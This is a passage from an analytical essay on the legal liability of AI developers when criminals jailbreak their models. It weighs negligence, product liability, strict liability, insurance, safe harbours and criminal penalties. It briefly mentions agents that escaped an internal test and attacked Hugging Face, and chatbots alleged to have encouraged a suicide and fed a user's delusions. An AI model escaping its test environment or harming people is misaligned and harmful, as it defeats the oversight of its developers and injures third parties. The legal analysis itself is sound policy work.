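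A criminal's decision to attack can count as an "intervening cause" that breaks the chain between the developer's carelessness and the injury, but the modern trend is for it to do so only if the crime was unforeseeable. Developers can hardly claim that jailbreaks are unforeseeable when they publish long reports about them. Under a traditional rule cited by Ramakrishnan, a crime also does not excuse careless conduct if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock cannot escape liability for a burglary simply by blaming the burglar.

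Even so, van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that courts have sometimes protected gun makers from liability for easily predictable misuse. States differ on the liability of gun makers and may well differ on that of AI developers, so the patient could have a good case in one state and none in another.

### What a $10 million safeguard is worth

In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand proposed a test for breach that American courts and textbooks still use. A careful person takes a precaution if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Where a precaution only makes the harm less likely, the comparison is

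*B* < Δ*P* × *L*,

where *B* is the precaution's cost, Δ*P* the reduction in probability and *L* the loss.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a $200 billion catastrophe. Basic safeguards costing $10 million would cut that chance to 1 percent. This would prevent $2 billion in expected harm, 200 times the cost of the safeguards, so leaving them out would be a clear breach. If the worst possible attack caused only $500 million in harm, the same reduction would be worth $5 million, and a careful developer could leave the safeguards out.

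The cost of the safeguards should include losses to legitimate users. If false positives waste two hours for each of 100,000 programmers whose time is worth $50 an hour, that adds $10 million. The safeguards would still be well worth the cost in the case of the $200 billion catastrophe, but they would now need to prevent twice as much harm to pass the test.

Liability gives the developer too little reason to pass the test when the harm would exceed the developer's assets, because it can't pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan's example has two more expensive options. The table shows what each is worth to the public and to the developer if the law makes the developer pay for any catastrophe, even if it wasn't careless.

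| Safeguards | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to others | Expected payment by the developer | Developer's total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

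The public would be best off with the comprehensive safeguards, which cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million in expected harm. But the basic set is the cheapest choice for the developer.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better here, because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. That is true of the advanced safeguards. If courts require them, the developer can spend $50 million on them and owe nothing, which is cheaper than spending $10 million on the basic set and expecting to pay $50 million in liability. He thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive set, but his figures don't support this, because moving up from the basic set would cost another $190 million and save at most $50 million in expected payments. On these numbers, only a regulator or the developer's own conscience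 would produce the best result.

Liability also falls short when victims rarely trace the harm to a model. Suppose an attack would cause $2 billion in damage, which this developer could pay in full. The basic safeguards cost $10 million and prevent $20 million in expected harm. But if victims trace only one attack in ten, the safeguards save the developer just $2 million. When victims rarely trace the harm and the developer also cannot pay in full, even the basic set in the table would save the developer only $5 million, which is less than it costs.

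If victims trace only one case in ten, courts could in theory make up for the missed cases by awarding ten times the damages in that one. But courts award punitive damages only for reckless or malicious conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that such awards should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Larger awards would also not help when the developer cannot pay them.

How a developer releases its model affects how often victims can trace an attack. The developer of a closed model can log requests, but someone running an open-weight model need not keep any record. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a jury can treat the choice itself as careless.

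### Product liability and the altered product

The patient could also argue that the model was a defective product. Her claim would then depend on the model itself rather than the developer's conduct, but she would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida accepted in 2025 that a chatbot was a product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce an appeal ruling. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal claim against AI developers based on product liability principles.

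If the model is a product, the patient has to show a defect, most likely in its design. Many courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness and ask whether a safer alternative was feasible, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test fits poorly when the injured person has never used the model, and Ramakrishnan worries that its focus on consumers would distract juries from harm to everyone else.

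The developer would then say that its product was safe until the criminal interfered with it. A 1980 New York case, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, supports this defence. A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a substantial alteration that defeated a key safety feature, even if the alteration was foreseeable. It added that manufacturers don't have to design safety features nobody can get around. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn people about removing a guard. Some other states hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they should have foreseen.

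The comparison with the safety gate fits a closed model poorly. The criminal sends text to the model but doesn't alter it, so the next user gets the same model. The developer also still controls the safeguards, knows from day 0 that they have a hole, and can repair it on its own servers. The defence fits open-weight models much better, because someone who strips out the refusal training has altered the product in the ordinary sense. In a state that follows *Robinson*, the developers of the least secure models could therefore have the best defence.

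Product liability is also limited to products that a company has sold or distributed. Negligence can cover cases that product liability would not, such as when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, or when a thief steals a model's parameters.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the pending suit closest to a jailbreak case. A California family filed it in August 2025 after their teenage son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the son had broken its terms of use by getting around its protective measures. If the courts accept the argument about terms of use, developers could defend themselves by showing that a user bypassed their safeguards. But the user here was also the person who died, so a ruling about his own misuse wouldn't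 necessarily apply when a user harms someone else.

Two other suits each share one feature with a claim by the victim of a hacker who jailbroke a model. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, the victim was not the user. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions about his mother before he killed her. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised images of her that Grok had produced, but her case concerns missing safeguards more than bypassed ones. Ramakrishnan lists no suit by the victim of a hacker who jailbroke a model.

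### Strict liability and insurance

Some jailbreaks will succeed even when the developer has taken reasonable care, and under negligence law the victim then bears the loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks the developer should pay, because it chose to release the model and the victim had no say. He would treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, alongside keeping wild animals and using explosives. People who engage in such activities are liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were.

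Weil argues that negligence law can't deal with dangers that current science can't predict or prevent, since there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". Ramakrishnan replies that the court can say the developer should not have released the model. Judges have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, even if it made the drug perfectly. This is a good answer for a model whose dangers plainly outweigh its benefits, but it doesn't help someone harmed by a model that was worth releasing despite the jailbreaks that were bound to follow.

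Ramakrishnan's better argument is that developers capture only part of the value of their models, so they would block too much if they had to pay for all the harm. His example is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner becomes able to steal from a crypto wallet. Under strict liability, its developer would have a reason to stop it from teaching beginners. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits, but a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about a particular request. A developer that pays for every break-in, and earns nothing extra for every bug a programmer fixes, would still make its model refuse to look for bugs. Ramakrishnan's argument is weaker for biological weapons, where a broad block inconveniences few people.

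Courts are unlikely to adopt Weil's rule on their own. They have generally applied strict liability to people who carry out dangerous activities, not to the companies that sell them the dangerous things they use. The leading summary of American tort law also excludes common activities from this kind of liability, and using powerful models is becoming more common.

A legislature could override all of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that the advocacy group published in July. A developer would be strictly liable if its AI model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and are powerful enough to cause such harm. For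 open-weight models, the developer would be responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even if someone had altered the model. Developers would therefore lose the safety-gate defence in the cases where it is strongest.

The totals can come from a single event or from any 12-month period. A model that helped criminals rob hundreds of small hospitals could therefore qualify, although no single robbery would. The hospital patient would have a claim if a court considered one hospital's records system critical infrastructure, but most victims of documented jailbreaks would have no claim.

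The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds all the evidence. Strict liability would remove that burden, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. It would also apply to the disasters that a developer is least able to pay for. The bill lets victims recover the full amount from any developer in the chain that produced the model, which helps if one of them can pay. Weil has suggested compulsory insurance, together with punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. Punitive damages are attractive because they punish recklessness while the company can still pay.

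In principle, insurance would correct the developer's incentives. If an insurer covered the whole $200 billion loss in the table and charged what it expected to pay, the premium would be $2 billion with basic safeguards and $200 million with comprehensive ones, making the comprehensive set the developer's cheapest option by far. However, no insurer would write that policy. Insurers worldwide paid well under $200 billion for all natural disasters in 2024, and they have decades of data on storms. Late in 2025, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

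Strict liability has unsettled insurance markets before. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford or obtain cover in the 1980s. A more realistic scheme would require developers to insure against losses of up to a few billion dollars and leave larger losses to government. Insurers would then have a reason to check how quickly developers fix jailbreaks, but they would need to find people able to judge this.

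### Safe harbours

Ball, a policy researcher, proposes that government license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer could choose to join one, and if it earned a certificate, nobody could sue it for harm that others caused by misusing its models. It would lose this safe harbour if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body proved too lenient, the government could cancel its licence, which would end the protection for every developer it had certified.

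He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, and a power company pays when a badly maintained line starts a fire but not when a customer misuses electricity. He argues that because intelligence is involved in everything people do, it is hard to name a misuse that a company selling it could not foresee. He also considers lawsuits wasteful. By his account, only about half the money in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

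Unlike a phone company, the developer of a closed model inspects requests and blocks those it judges dangerous. It has taken on the job of stopping misuse, so it seems fair to ask whether it did the job with care. Ball would reply that the certifying body checks this before anyone is hurt. But an annual audit could easily miss a jailbreak reported the week after the auditors leave, and under his scheme the hospital patient would receive nothing for the developer's ordinary carelessness. The certificate would have to depend on prompt repairs throughout the year, and the developer could pay into a compensation fund in return for its legal protection.

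Cancelling a private body's licence is also a drastic remedy, because careful developers would lose their protection over another developer's mistakes. Officials might hesitate to cancel the licence of a body that had certified half the industry.

Illinois's SB 3444 offered developers more protection and required less of them. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", including 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers who met these conditions would have been protected even if they were negligent. The Future of Life Institute's bill has similar thresholds but would make developers liable for catastrophes even if they had been careful. OpenAI supported SB 3444 but later backed away from it.

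A single standard for the whole industry is a reasonable aim, because it would spare developers from different standards set by juries in 50 states. But a published report is weak evidence of how well safeguards work. A developer could publish one, take 60 days to make a repair that should have taken ten, and keep its protection if a court found the delay negligent but not reckless. A better safe harbour would depend on what the developer did, including how quickly it repaired known jailbreaks.

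### Criminal liability

Because companies can treat damages as a business expense, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate crime, based on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. A court could put a convicted company on probation, order it to build a compliance programme or make it withdraw a model.

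Slabe is mainly concerned with agents that act on their own, such as those in the Hugging Face attack. His defence also refers to AI that "materially" assists harm, so the offence might cover a jailbreak, but a legislature would have to say so. He sympathises with Weil's strict liability for compensation but rejects strict liability in criminal law, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the meaning of a conviction.

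The offence might make little difference in practice. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes that the threat alone will change how companies behave. A prosecutor would have the same difficulty as the patient in proving that the model contributed to the harm, and the criminal standard of proof is higher. But prosecutors have investigative powers that a patient's lawyer lacks, and they don't need a victim willing to sue. Hugging Face, for example, chose to work with OpenAI on repairs instead of suing it.

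### Does liability discourage record-keeping?

A jailbreak report can be damaging evidence against a developer because it shows that the flaw existed and that the developer knew about it, which can expose the developer to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan fears that liability therefore discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, as it has discouraged makers of toxic substances. This especially worries him because so much of the expertise on frontier AI is inside the companies.

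Liability mainly discourages developers from recording jailbreak reports when they expect to leave the flaws unrepaired. A record showing that a developer fixed a flaw quickly is its best defence, but a record of a report it did not act on could be ruinous. Some unrepaired flaws will be ones that a careful developer has sensibly ranked as minor, and its lawyers may still not want that ranking in writing.

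Ignoring a report doesn't remove the evidence, because the researcher has a copy. Barton-Cooper could show a court his October 2025 email to SpaceXAI and the automated reply. A company that wanted to avoid such evidence would do better to offer no proper reporting channel, only something like Google's feedback buttons. No public evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits led SpaceXAI or Google to handle reports this way. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same tort law and pay people to report jailbreaks, so liability can't be the main reason for the difference. Liability may have more influence on what employees write in internal messages, which outsiders rarely see unless there is a lawsuit.

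Strict liability would give the developer less reason to hide its carelessness but more reason to avoid collecting proof that its model caused harm. Ramakrishnan also points out that victims suing for negligence have to search for internal documents, and that publicity from such cases may deter companies more than the damages do.

Safe harbours can give developers a reason to avoid learning about risks. Recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and disregarding it. Under SB 3444, a developer that never read a vulnerability report might therefore keep its protection, while one that read the report and postponed the repair might lose it. Legislators could remove this incentive by protecting only developers that run an open reporting channel and keep a dated log.

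Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already removes one obstacle to repairs, because a plaintiff generally cannot use repairs made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective. The rule doesn't cover earlier test results or reports, so a developer worried about liability would still rather not create them.

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer loses a case and had failed to discover or disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. Under his proposal, directors who had not hired investigators could also be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that such rules would be enough without regulation. Courts could also presume against a developer whose records are missing, as the European directive lets them do when a developer refuses to disclose evidence. The offence Slabe proposes would also encourage good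 record-keeping, because a company would have to prove it took precautions. The simplest protection against missing records is for a third party, such as an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, to keep the dates.

### The software precedent

Software companies have sold insecure products for decades and have rarely paid for the break-ins that followed. Their licences disclaim most responsibility, and courts usually enforce these terms between businesses. Most losses are financial, which negligence law seldom covers. Criminals carry out the attacks, often against customers that had not installed an available patch or had set up the software badly. Courts have never settled whether software is a product.

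The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shifting more liability to software makers, with a safe harbour for those that followed secure development practices. Congress did not pass such a law. Contracts still determine much of what a customer can recover. After a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in July 2024, Delta Air Lines sued the company for about $500 million in losses. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue most of its claims, including one for gross negligence, while CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta limited what it might owe.

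A developer that hosts its model loses several of these defences. The hospital patient never accepted the developer's terms, so those terms can't limit her claim, and her injury is physical. Customers have no patch to install, so they can't be at fault for failing to install one. The developer can also see requests as they arrive, unlike a company that sold a program on a disc. Whether the product was safe on the day of sale therefore matters less than what the developer did after it learned of the flaw.

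The developer's other defences remain. A company that loses only money will still struggle to sue, and most victims will not know which model the attacker used, if any. Business customers hurt by prompt injection have usually agreed to the developer's terms, so they are in much the same position as Delta. The hospital might also share the blame if it had ignored an ordinary software patch that would have kept the criminal out. Depending on the state, the patient could then recover all the damages from the developer, or only the developer's share as decided by a jury.
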